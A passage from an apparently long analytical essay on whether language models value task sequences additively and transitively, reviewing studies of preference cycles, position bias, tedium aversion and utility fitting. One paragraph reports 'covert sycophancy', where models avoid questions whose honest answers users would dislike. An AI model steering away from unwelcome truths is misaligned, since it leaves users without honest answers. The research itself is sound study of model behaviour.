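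The worst-task rule violates independence because it produces ties. When the other task is the sabotage plan, the pair is worth −5 whether the model also writes the poem or the denial narrative. When the other task is the filter guide, the pair is worth 1.5 with the poem and −4 with the denial narrative. GPT-5 mini would behave this way if one serious harm made a whole sequence unacceptable, so comparing poem-and-sabotage with denial-and-sabotage would test that explanation directly.

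Narens and Luce describe a family of rules that covers both the sum and the average. In 1959 Johann Pfanzagl gave conditions under which the value of a combination has the form

v(x then y) = a·v(x) + b·v(y) + c

with a and b positive. If a and b are both 1 and c is 0, the rule is a sum. If combining a thing with an exact copy of itself leaves its value unchanged, then a and b must add to 1 and c must be 0, which makes the rule a weighted average. Mass behaves in the first way, and the temperature of two gases mixed in fixed proportions behaves in the second. For tasks, the distinction comes down to whether doing two equally good things is better than doing one. A fixed penalty for having a second task, one possible explanation of Haiku's results, is a negative value of c.

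Comparing options of different lengths helps distinguish a sum from an average. The poem alone is worth 2. The poem followed by the filter guide is worth 3.5 under a sum, 1.75 under an average and 1.5 under the worst-task rule. An additive model should therefore choose the longer option over the poem alone 82% of the time, an averaging model 44%, and a worst-task model 38%. With disliked tasks, the sum and the average move in the opposite directions. The sabotage plan alone is worth −5, and adding the denial narrative lowers the value to −9 under a sum but raises it to −4.5 under an average, so an averaging model would prefer doing both tasks to doing the sabotage plan alone.

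### Why the correlation is high under every rule

Across the six pairs in the table, the sums have a correlation of 1.00 with the averages and 0.82 with the values under the worst-task rule. Under a rule that counted only the best task, the correlation would be 0.80. As in Gambee's experiment, the tasks fall into a liked group and a refused group.

Leaving out the harmful tasks removes that division, but the correlation is still not a good test. With five harmless tasks rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the worst-task rule has a correlation of 0.87 with the sums across the ten pairs, slightly higher than before. This is because the worst task's rating is one of the two numbers in the sum and the other number is at least as high, so a pair whose worst task is rated highly must also have a high sum.

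Changing the zero or the unit doesn't affect a correlation. If a model valued each sequence at half the sum of its tasks' values, minus 3, the correlation would still be 1.00. But the poem and the filter guide together would be worth −1.25, and the model would usually choose to do nothing instead. A correlation therefore can't detect the part of additivity that Haiku's results contradict.

### How people value sequences and sets

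People don't reliably value a sequence as the sum of its parts either, and they depart from adding in recognizable ways. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) challenged the assumptions that people are impatient and that they value sequences additively. The two had earlier surveyed Harvard undergraduates about restaurant dinners. 86% preferred dinner at a fancy French restaurant to dinner at a local Greek one. Of those, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. When asked to choose the order of the two dinners, 57% put the Greek dinner first.

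Koopmans' formula can't fit both majorities, because wanting the French dinner sooner requires a discount factor below 1 and wanting it second requires one above 1. Separate scales for the two months could still fit both, so this result alone doesn't rule out independence.

Another of their questions does contradict independence. Respondents planned dinners for three weekends and chose whether to have a French dinner on the first or the second. When the third weekend was dinner at home, 16% chose the first. When it was a lobster dinner, 54% did. Within each version, the third weekend was the same for both options, so under independence it should not have affected the choice. Respondents seem to have wanted their good dinners spread out, which depends on the whole sequence and can't be captured by valuing each weekend separately.

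A preference for improvement can also cost people money. Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) offered respondents a choice between five-year salary profiles, one rising from $23,000 to $27,000 and one falling from $27,000 to $23,000. Most respondents (83%) chose the rising profile. The falling profile pays the same total but more of it early, so anyone who saved the early surplus could end up with more.

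In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues tested choices about real discomfort. Each of 32 students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and some extra. Someone who adds up the pain would avoid the longer trial, but someone who averages it would prefer that trial because the milder ending lowers the average pain. Kahneman and his colleagues' own explanation was that people remember the worst moment and the end, and largely neglect duration.

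The same effect occurs with sets of objects. In *Less Is Better* (1998), Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces. People who saw only one set offered an average of $32.69 for the smaller or $23.25 for the larger. People who saw both offered slightly more for the larger, $32.03 against $29.70. In *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind* (2002), John List found a similar reversal in real bids at a sports card show. Traders who saw only one bundle bid more for ten good baseball cards than for the same ten plus three in poor condition, but those who saw both bid more for the thirteen.

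The effect of seeing both sets together matters for how researchers should question a model. When a chooser sees two options side by side and one contains everything in the other plus something useful, the right answer is obvious. A chooser who sees each option only alongside unrelated alternatives has to judge it as a whole, and the broken saucers make the whole set seem worse. Gambee compared sequences only with others of the same length, so his models never saw a task next to a sequence that contained it.

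### Good reasons not to add

Only some of these departures are mistakes. In the cold water experiment, the longer trial was worse by the students' own standard, assuming they wanted less pain. In Hsee's experiment, the people who saw both sets corrected the error. The diners who spread out their treats made no such error, since two excellent dinners in a row may be less enjoyable than two with a gap between them.

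Tasks can interact in the same way. They may complement each other. If the model designs the deep-sea creature and then writes a monologue in its voice, the second task is easier and more interesting after the first, so the pair could reasonably be worth more than the sum of their separate values. Tasks may also be repetitive. If much of a poem's appeal lies in finding an idea, a second poem on a similar subject could be worth less than the first. Order also matters when one task uses the result of another, since a summary is worth little before the text it summarizes exists.

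In all these cases, the value of one task depends on whether the other is present, so the condition for adding their values doesn't hold. An economist would usually treat the pair as a single good with its own value and would find nothing irrational in the choices. The pair should still have a stable place in a ranking. If a model prefers the pair to doing nothing under one wording but prefers doing nothing under another, its ranking is unstable, which is a separate problem from non-additivity.

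It is also reasonable to refuse a whole sequence because one part is harmful. If the model must accept or reject the sequence as a whole, agreeing to write a harmless poem and make a lethal virus means agreeing to make the virus. Developers train models to decline such requests, and a model that did so consistently would give much the same low value to every sequence containing a serious harm. This violates independence, but it is what most people would want the model to do. A high additivity score on such sequences would be worrying if it meant the model would agree to make the virus as long as the sequence included enough pleasant tasks.

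Choosing a worse total is harder to justify. The clearest case is one where the longer option contains everything in the shorter one, the model likes the added task on its own, and the tasks don't interfere. A model that regularly turns down the longer option under those conditions gives up something it would otherwise choose. Haiku's reversal could be such a case, but a step-by-step filter guide is fairly long and may be less attractive after another task. Ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

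### A test that would tell the rules apart

A better experiment would leave out the harmful tasks, or study them separately, and use tasks that are pleasant, neutral or dull for the model. It would compare single tasks, sequences and the opt-out with one another, so that all their values are measured from the same zero. Six tasks give 37 options: 6 single tasks, 30 ordered pairs of different tasks and the opt-out. Comparing every option with every other takes 666 comparisons. Asking each comparison in five wordings, with the two options in both positions, takes 6,660 questions, a manageable number for a program to send to a small model.

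A few of those comparisons would provide most of the evidence. In this example, the poem is still worth 2 and the filter guide 1.5, and there are two dull tasks, retyping a price list (−1) and alphabetizing a thousand surnames (−2). The table shows how often a model would choose the first option in each comparison. The last column is for a model that adds the tasks' values but subtracts a fixed penalty of 4 for having a second task.

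| Comparison | Sum | Average | Worst task only | Sum with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem then filter, over poem alone | 82% | 44% | 38% | 8% |
| Surnames then price list, over surnames alone | 27% | 62% | 50% | 1% |
| Surnames then poem, over surnames then price list | 95% | 82% | 50% | 95% |

The second row adapts the cold water experiment, using tasks instead of pain. A model that judges a sequence by its average would accept extra dull work because the added work is less dull than the rest. If answers to longer options are noisier, the percentages will move toward 50% but should not cross it, so which side of 50% a result falls on is more reliable evidence than its exact size.

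If answers were independent, about a dozen would usually be enough to distinguish 82% from 44% in the first row. Distinguishing 44% from 38% would take about 500, so the third row is better for telling the average rule from the worst-task rule. A real study would need more answers than this, because answers to the same few wordings are not fully independent.

The experimenter could then fit Pfanzagl's formula to all the comparisons and estimate a, b and c. Unequal a and b would mean that order matters, and a negative c would indicate a penalty for length. If tasks interact, the formula would predict some pairs badly. To test for this, the experimenter should choose in advance some pairs that obviously go together, some that repeat each other, and some with no connection. If only the first two kinds depart from the sum, the ordinary explanation is that those tasks complement or duplicate each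 other.

Studies also need to report direct comparisons separately, because the human results suggest that these may disagree with the fitted ratings. As in Hsee's reversal, a model might choose the poem and filter guide over the poem alone when it compares the two options directly, but choose the poem alone more readily than the pair when each is offered against doing nothing.

The experimenter could also offer the tasks one at a time. If Haiku turns down the pair, but accepts the poem, writes it, and then accepts the filter guide, then having just written a poem can't be making the filter guide unattractive. The refusal would instead depend on whether the tasks were offered together or separately.

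## Longer and shorter bundles that the model must carry out

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made twenty models start work on the tasks they chose, whereas Gambee's models never had to do theirs. One of the three experiments offered a choice between a shorter and a longer list of the same kind of item, such as 20 or 40 temperatures to convert. Each list is a bundle, meaning several tasks offered together with no stated order. Because the items are so alike, additivity gives a simple prediction of which list a model should choose. Wang and colleagues were studying tedium and did not test additivity, so the conclusions about it below are inferred from their design and results.

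### Choosing a task and then doing it

In all three experiments, the model wrote A or B on the first line of its answer and then went ahead with that option, so its choices are revealed preferences in the strict sense. Besides the lists, the models chose between questions like those people post on Quora, and between work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations. Full answers to the GDPval tasks would have been expensive, so the experimenters cut them off after 300 tokens without telling the models. The model calls cost about $800 in total.

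The twenty models came from ten providers. Wang and colleagues measured the models' capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score. Scores ranged from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

The design resembles economics experiments in which people receive what they choose, but it is less clear what a model loses by writing a longer answer. Wang and colleagues measured effort by the number of output tokens, including any reasoning. They acknowledge that effort may be something else for a model, or that the concept may not apply to models at all.

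### Twice as much of the same thing

Each trial in the length experiment offered the model a choice between n and 2n items of one task type. The three tedious types were converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, writing numbers as Roman numerals, and alphabetizing words. The three creative types were writing crossword clues, inventing humorous expansions of acronyms, and writing one-sentence metaphors. For most types, the pairs of lengths were 5 or 10 items, 10 or 20, 20 or 40, 40 or 80, and 80 or 160. Metaphors take more words each, so their pairs ran from 1 or 2 items up to 16 or 32. Each model had 30 trials for each pair of lengths of each type, or 900 in all, with the two lists presented in random order.

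For each model and task type, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve showing how the chance of choosing the shorter list changes with its length in tokens. They then averaged the curve over the middle of the model's range of lengths. The tedium gap is the average for tedious tasks minus the average for creative ones. A model that avoids long answers regardless of the task would choose the shorter list for both kinds, so its gap would be near zero.

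The models usually chose the shorter list more often when the work was tedious, and this gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the gap's correlation with the intelligence index was 0.83 (p = 0.01). Among the nine that do not reason first, it was 0.58 (p = 0.10), which is weak evidence with so few models. The other two models adjust how much they reason, and are too few for a separate fit. The trend also depends partly on which developers' models are included, and was weakest without Google's Gemini models (r = 0.49, p = 0.05).

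The gap grew for different reasons in the two groups. More capable reasoning models chose shorter tedious lists and longer creative ones, whereas in the non-reasoning group the change was mainly in choices between tedious lists. Across all twenty models, the tendency to choose shorter creative lists had almost no correlation with capability (r = −0.03), because it moved in opposite directions in the two groups as capability increased.

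The two kinds of task may differ in more than tedium. A temperature conversion is either right or wrong, so a longer list gives the model more chances to make a mistake, whereas a metaphor has no single correct answer. A model might therefore choose the shorter list of tedious tasks to avoid errors. More capable models should make fewer errors, so this explanation fits the capability trend only if they are also better at anticipating their errors.

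### What additivity predicts

Suppose each item has the same value u to the model, and values add. A list of n items is worth nu and a list of 2n items is worth 2nu, so the shorter list is worth more by −nu. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

P(shorter) = 1 / (1 + exp(nu))

If u is negative, the model prefers the shorter list, and its preference gets stronger as the lists get longer. The table shows the predictions for three invented values of u.

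| Items in the shorter list | u = −0.02 | u = −0.05 | u = +0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 56% | 48% |
| 10 | 55% | 62% | 45% |
| 20 | 60% | 73% | 40% |
| 40 | 69% | 88% | 31% |
| 80 | 83% | 98% | 17% |

No column crosses 50%. A model that dislikes each item should choose the shorter list more than half the time at every length, and a model that likes each item should choose the longer one. A model that preferred ten metaphors over five, but forty over eighty, would not have a constant value per item.

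Additivity also determines how quickly the preference should strengthen as the lists get longer. The log-odds of choosing the shorter list (the logarithm of its chance of being chosen divided by the longer list's chance) equal −nu, so they should double whenever the lists double in length. With u = −0.02, they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 for n = 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. A model that valued a list at the average of its items would choose each list half the time at every length.

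The tedium gap doesn't test any of this. It measures only how much more strongly the model prefers shorter lists for tedious items than for creative ones, averaged over all lengths. An additive model could have a large gap, but so could a model that gave the shorter list the same 65% chance at every length.

### The fitted curves

The appendix to *AI Revealed Preferences* has a separate curve for each of the six task types in each of the twenty models. All 120 have the form

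P(shorter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b log₂T)))

where T is the average number of tokens in the answer to the shorter list, and a and b are fitted numbers. If every item takes about the same number of tokens, doubling the list adds 1 to log₂T and therefore adds b to the log-odds. Under additivity, the log-odds should double instead. The two patterns agree exactly only if the model is indifferent at every length.

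This makes the curves a poor guide to whether a model's preference crosses 50%. If choices followed the first column of the table, fitting this formula would give about 49% at 5 items and 77% at 80, instead of 52% and 83%. The fitted curve would cross 50% even though the model preferred the shorter list at every length. So a slight crossing at the short end doesn't count against additivity, and a smooth rise gives it little support.

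A better test would use the share of shorter choices at each length to check whether the log-odds grow in proportion to n. Wang and colleagues have released the models' stored responses, so this would not require rerunning the experiment. Thirty trials give a standard error of about 9 percentage points near 50%, too large to distinguish 52% from 50%. The longest lists are more informative, because at 80 items the predicted share for u = −0.02 is 83%.

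Position bias would also affect the size of the log-odds. Suppose a model favors whichever list comes first by 2.3 units on the Bradley–Terry scale, or 400 Elo points. In the first column, its chance of choosing the shorter list at 80 items would fall from 83% to about 66% when averaged over both positions. The model would still favor the shorter list overall, but the log-odds would no longer double, so the test would need a term for position.

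Some task types also suit the test better than others. Temperatures and Roman numerals suit it best, since converting 40 items is the same work as converting 20 and then another 20. Sorting 40 words takes more work than sorting two lists of 20, because the two sorted lists still have to be merged, so even an additive model could treat it as more than twice the work of sorting 20. Metaphors are also less suitable than conversions because the model may run out of good ideas.

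### What lists of identical items cannot show

Even if the log-odds doubled exactly as predicted, the model might not be adding the values of single tasks. Suppose it values each conversion at +0.03 but subtracts 0.05 for every item after the first. A list of n items is then worth

0.03n − 0.05(n − 1) = 0.05 − 0.02n

The constant 0.05 cancels because it is the same for both lists, so the model's choices match the column for u = −0.02. But this model would rather do one conversion than nothing, and would rather do nothing than three. Haiku 4.5 showed a reversal of this kind when it rated doing nothing above sequences of tasks it liked. Wang and colleagues did not offer an opt-out in the length experiment, so their results can't show whether this reversal also happens with lists.

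For the same reason, a model can be averse to tedium and still prefer tedious work to doing nothing. A model might value a list of n conversions at 3 − 0.02n and doing nothing at 0. It would always prefer the shorter of two lists, but it would choose any list of fewer than 150 conversions over doing nothing.

An unexpected curve could not rule out every additive account either. If the fortieth conversion can be worth less than the first, as conjoint measurement allows, every pattern of preferences among lists of identical items will fit some set of position values. The length experiment can only test the stronger assumption that every repetition has the same value, which Gambee's sums also require. A more general test of additivity would need lists that mix different items.

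### Questions and jobs

The other two experiments produced ratings for single options. Each model chose between questions from ten categories. Nine contained real questions from Quora, and the tenth contained "leisure" questions. To make these, Wang and colleagues let the models write whatever they liked, which was mostly reflective essays on subjects such as memory and attention, and then generated questions that would call for similar answers. Nearly all the models preferred the leisure category, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, and all twenty models disliked giving ethical judgments and recommending products.

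The synthetic questions might also differ from the real ones in style. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by generating casual questions of varying length and grammar, modeled on real examples.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of fifteen features of a question, holding the others constant. Questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome scored 310 Elo points lower than questions whose honest answer was unlikely to be unwelcome. They call this covert sycophancy, since a model that avoids such a question never has to flatter anyone. But the models had to skip one of the two questions in every trial, so the result doesn't show that they would evade such a question if a user asked it directly.

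The models agreed less about job tasks than about questions. The median correlation between two models' category ratings was 0.79 for questions and 0.53 for the industry sectors of the GDPval tasks. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest, and real estate ranked lowest.

Wang and colleagues argue that preferences such as tedium aversion are emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Developers have good reason to want a model that will alphabetize a long list. But models also learn from human writing, in which people often complain about dull work, and could pick up the preference there. Testing this would require models that have not yet been trained to be assistants, which Wang and colleagues did not have access to.

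Their ratings of individual questions would also be hard to add together. They divided the 200 questions into 20 groups of ten, with one question from each category in each group, and compared questions only within a group. The groups share no questions, so by Cattelan's rule their comparisons can't be combined. The fitting method puts all the ratings on a common scale by pulling them toward zero, which relies on an assumption about the groups rather than a measurement.

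### Cycles and the order of the options

Within a group, however, every question is paired with every other, so the raw choices can be checked for cycles. Each group of ten questions contains 120 triples, for a total of 2,400 across the 20 groups. The GDPval tasks, in 20 groups of nine, give 1,680 triples. Wang and colleagues calculated the share of triples that formed a cycle and compared the logarithm of that share with capability.

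On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (r = −0.67, p < 0.01, twenty models). Wang and colleagues present this as confirming an earlier finding about stated preferences. Six other measures of capability also correlated negatively with cycles, from −0.64 to −0.82. On the GDPval tasks, the correlations for those six measures were weaker, from −0.41 to −0.63.

Position bias could produce much of this pattern. The ratings include a correction for it, but the cycle counts use the uncorrected choices. The order of the options is random, so a model that always picked the first option would effectively choose at random in each pair, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles.

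A weaker bias has a weaker effect. For three invented tasks rated 2, 1 and 0, with one answer for each pair, Bradley–Terry noise alone produces a cycle 13% of the time. With the same ratings, a position bias of 200 Elo points raises this to 16%, and a bias of 400 points raises it to 22%.

Many of the twenty models had biases of this size. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option by 964 Elo points, which means odds of 257 to 1 for the first of two equally rated tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the second by 639. The direction could also change with the material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second of two questions by 284 points but the first of two work tasks by 196. Models that always or sometimes reason before answering had much less bias. Their average absolute bias was 94 points on questions and 101 on work tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for the other models. Most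 of the strongest models reason first, so capability, reasoning and low position bias tend to occur together.

To check how much this matters, Wang and colleagues left out every model with a bias of 200 points or more. On the questions, the correlation among the remaining fourteen models weakened to −0.60 (p = 0.02). The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, weakened to −0.43 and was no longer significant (p = 0.13). On the GDPval tasks, the correlation among the remaining thirteen models was −0.25 (p = 0.42). They accept that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the GDPval trend.

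Thirteen models are too few to rule out a remaining trend. The 95% confidence interval around −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, which is consistent with both a strong decline in cycles and a moderate increase. The GDPval data therefore don't show whether more capable models have fewer cycles for reasons other than position bias.

Random answers also make the trend harder to interpret. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with wider gaps between their ratings. In the three-task example without position bias, doubling the gaps cuts the chance of a cycle from 13% to 3%, even though the ranking is perfectly transitive in both cases. Fewer cycles and stronger preferences may therefore reflect the same change.

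### Are position-driven choices incoherent?

Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer the results for all twenty models. They think it should not matter whether cycles come from position bias or inconsistent values, because the preferences are "incoherent either way."

This is reasonable if the concern is how a model will behave in use. A person who relies on a model to choose between suppliers is badly served if the answer depends on which name came first, whatever the cause. Someone who controls the order could also steer the model toward a particular choice.

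It is less convincing as an answer to whether the model has a stable ranking of tasks. A model could value the filter guide at 2, the creature at 1 and the poem at 0, add 2.3 to whichever task comes first, and always choose the task with the higher total. If the three pairs put the filter before the creature, the creature before the poem, and the poem before the filter, the model picks the first task each time. Its choices then form a cycle, even though its rule and its value for each task never change. The cycle depends on the order in which the experimenter places the tasks as well as on the model's values.

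Cycles in a model's preferences may come from the order in which the options are listed, and this explanation can be tested. If it is right, asking about every pair in both orders and combining the answers should remove the cycles, whereas they should remain if the values themselves are inconsistent. Without such a test, counting "the poem, listed first" and "the poem, listed second" as different options could excuse any cycle.

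Most of the evidence on this comes from models judging texts, which is a different task from choosing work. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers written by other models. For GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, showing each pair of answers in both orders reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with assigning positions at random, the method Wang and colleagues used. Some non-transitivity remained, and Xu and colleagues concluded that position bias was a major cause but not the only one.

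Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked six small models to compare school texts and student essays in both orders. They found no strict cycles (0.0%) for any model on either collection. This is partly because they counted a pair as a tie if the model's answer changed with the order, so a strict cycle required three answers that each stayed the same in both orders. The remaining non-transitivity mostly involved ties, as when a model could not separate A from B or B from C but did separate A from C. It correlated strongly with how often the models changed their answers when the order changed (r = 0.928), and those changes were concentrated among texts that human raters had scored as close.

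These results suggest that many of the cycles Wang and colleagues counted would disappear if they presented each pair in both orders. Some inconsistency would probably remain, since Chawla and colleagues controlled for order and wording and still found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity in every model and dataset they tested.

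## Whether one utility function fits a model's choices

If a model's preferences are complete and transitive, some utility function fits them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted such functions to the choices of 23 models and concluded that large models have coherent value systems. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar altered some of the same options step by step and found significant incoherence in even the most capable models they tested.

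Both studies used questions about single outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money, not about tasks or sequences. Their results are direct evidence about transitivity but only indirect evidence about additivity.

### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug, spending three hours translating legal documents, or physicists discovering a new particle. The models saw two outcomes at a time and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers ran each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, to get the share of answers favoring each outcome. The models never had to act on their answers, so these are stated preferences.

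There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues asked about roughly 9,000 of them, chosen adaptively, and fitted a version of Thurstone's model to the answers:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here μ is an outcome's rating and σ² is the variance of its appeal from one occasion to the next. Unlike the version described earlier, this one allows some options to have more noise than others. Suppose A, B and C have ratings of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Then A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time, whereas strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 99%. The violations of strong stochastic transitivity that Chawla and colleagues found in every language model they tested are therefore compatible with a good fit to this utility model.

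To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues held back some comparisons and measured how accurately the ratings predicted which option the model chose more often. This accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge (r = 0.76). Cycles became rarer with scale and fell below 1% of triples for the largest models. Wang and colleagues also found that cycles became rarer with scale when models had to carry out their choices, although position bias may explain much of that decline.

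For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same model to random answers. The table compares those results with GPT-4o's. The paper gives the chance of a cycle as a logarithm, and the percentages here assume base 10. The last column is calculated for an imaginary chooser that sorts outcomes into five equal grades, from very bad to very good. It always picks the outcome with the higher grade and flips a coin between outcomes of the same grade.

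| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o | Five-grade sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share for the more popular option | 58.7% | 90.3% | 92% |
| Accuracy on held-back comparisons | 50.3% | 92.0% | 90% |
| Triples that form a cycle | 33% | 2.5% | 1% |

GPT-4o clearly wasn't answering at random, but the imaginary sorter does about as well, and it chooses between outcomes of the same grade by flipping a coin. Only a fifth of pairs share a grade, and half of those choices can be guessed correctly, so 90% of the sorter's choices are predicted correctly overall. A cycle needs three outcomes of the same grade, which happens in one triple out of 25. Coin flips turn a quarter of those triples into cycles, so 1% of all triples are cycles.

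GPT-4o may well make finer distinctions than this, but these measures can't show it, because a set that runs from coffee mugs to new particles contains many easy comparisons. The evidence from inside the models has the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues could recover the ratings from the internal activity of larger Llama models with a linear formula, though not from that of the smallest one. Such a formula might also work if the models only distinguished roughly between good and bad.

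### Gambles, delays and quantities

The lottery test checks how far apart the ratings are as well as their order. A typical lottery was a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a model maximizes expected utility, the lottery's rating should equal the average of its outcomes' ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues derived the lotteries' ratings from the models' choices and compared them with these weighted averages. The average error was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (r = −0.87). The same pattern held for uncertain events without stated probabilities, such as an upcoming election.

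This is a kind of additivity, but it applies when only one of the outcomes will happen. It doesn't imply that two outcomes received together are worth the sum of their ratings, as the study's results on quantity show.

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated exchange rates, meaning how many units of one good a model would trade for a unit of another. For this they needed a curve relating each good's rating to its quantity N, and a logarithm fitted most goods well:

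u(N) = a ln N + b

Goods that the logarithmic curve fitted badly were left out. On this curve, doubling a quantity always adds the same amount to its rating. With a = 1, going from 10 lives saved to 20 adds 0.69, while going from 1,000 to 1,010 adds 0.01. The same ten lives add about one-seventieth as much in the second case, so the rating of a total is not the sum of the ratings of its units.

Rescaling the utilities could still make the units add, as with the square-root penalties discussed earlier. The quantity exp(u/a) is proportional to N, so a model that follows the logarithmic curve ranks amounts of one good in the same order as an additive model would. Gambles can distinguish the two scales. If the model averages its logarithmic ratings over a lottery, it should prefer saving 100 people for certain (rating 4.6) to an even chance of saving 1,000 or 1 (average rating 3.5). An additive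 model that maximized expected utility would take the gamble, because it saves about 500 people on average. One utility function can therefore fit all of a model's choices, including its gambles, without being additive.

Wang and colleagues always offered a choice between a list of tasks and one twice as long. A model with logarithmic utility would choose the shorter list at the same rate whatever the lists' length, while a model with additive utility would show a stronger preference as the lists got longer.

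The results on delay fit a single utility function less well. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models get larger, the way they discount later rewards becomes more like people's, following a hyperbolic curve such as 1/(1 + kt) instead of the exponential one, ρᵗ, that Koopmans' stationarity condition requires. If k = 1.5 per day, two apples tomorrow are worth 2/2.5 = 0.8 apples today, so a model offered one apple today or two tomorrow takes the one. If both dates are 30 days later, the single apple is worth 0.022 and the pair 0.042, so the model chooses to wait for the pair. Its ranking is consistent on any given day but changes as the dates approach.

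### Objections to the wording

Mazeika and colleagues described the options as observations about the world and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. Critics object that the answer may then depend on everything else an observation implies. Suppose a model is told that ten people have escaped a famine. In a country where famine is common, only the escape is new information. In a rich country, the report also implies that a famine has begun. A model could rate the report from the rich country lower without valuing those ten lives any less.

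The paper's first author has replied that the wording was deliberate, because the aim was to rate states of the world against an assumed baseline. On this view, the famine problem doesn't arise in the comparison of lives between countries, because those outcomes mention only terminal illness, which people die of everywhere. But when one critic reran the comparison with a prompt that made clear that the two options were mutually exclusive, the gaps between countries became much smaller.

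The first author also accepted that a model doesn't have a single utility function. When models reason before answering, their exchange rates between lives move much closer to one for one. This narrows the original claim a good deal. One function may fit the choices a model makes under a fixed wording and amount of reasoning, but a different one may fit when either changes.

The wording also affects whether the ratings can be added up. If two items of news imply the same famine, each rating reflects the famine, so the sum counts it twice.

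Position bias raises a separate objection. If a model picks the first option in both orders, averaging gives each outcome 50%, so the fitted utilities are equal. The first author responds that models use position to express indifference, much as a person with no preference might always tick the first box. That is plausible for options close in value, but a strong position bias could also override a modest, real preference, and averaging would hide that preference.

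### Six axioms in portfolio choices

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models a narrower and more precise kind of choice, between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The 170 portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

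A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score, called a logit. At the usual sampling setting, the chance of drawing "A" instead of "B" follows exactly from the difference between their logits by the Bradley–Terry formula. So for the seven models with published weights, Buchanan and Foster could read a preference's strength directly from the logits. For the other five, they mostly relied on repeated answers. A cycle can't arise within a single prompt, where each option has one score, but it can arise across prompts because the model computes new scores for each one.

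They tested six axioms and scored each from 0 to 1. They corrected for position bias by showing the portfolios in different positions in every test except the reflexivity test, which was meant to measure the effect of position.

| Axiom | What it requires | Scores across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the allowed letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two copies of one portfolio have equal chances | 0.000 to 0.836 |
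| Monotonicity | The model prefers a portfolio with more return and less risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | A gradual change from a worse to a better portfolio passes through indifference | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | The third choice agrees with the first two | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

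Completeness here only means following the answer format, a much weaker requirement than being able to compare any two options.

Buchanan and Foster scored transitivity only when the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Random choices would score 0.5. Their text reports a lowest score of 0.957, for Qwen 3 8B, but their table lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.857, which means about one in seven of its chains were intransitive. In Gambee's experiment, the same model rated doing nothing above pairs of tasks it liked. Scores also varied somewhat with wording, from 0.90 to 0.96 for Qwen 3 8B across three versions of the prompt.

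Position bias is strong when models have no other basis for choosing. In the reflexivity test, which offered the same portfolio under two labels, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same label nearly every time. Buchanan and Foster point out that an investor loses nothing from this, since the portfolios are identical. The result also lends some support to the idea that models express indifference through position, because the same models never failed the monotonicity test after the correction for position.

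More models failed independence of irrelevant alternatives than any other property except reflexivity. For Gemma 4, which scored 0.122, adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the odds between those two by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 0.920, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

However, these scores depend on the unit of the logits. An extra percentage point of expected return, with the risk term held constant, raises Gemma 4's logit by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.039. Dividing the scores by these figures expresses the third portfolio's effect on each model's preference in points of return, about 1.8 for Gemma 4 and 4.1 for Llama. The conversion is rough because the scores are averages, but it reverses the order of the two models. Buchanan and Foster's retraining runs also suggest that the unit affects the scores. When they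 trained Llama 3.1 8B toward the same attitude to risk with larger and larger gaps between logits, its independence score fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

They then fitted a utility function with a single preference parameter:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

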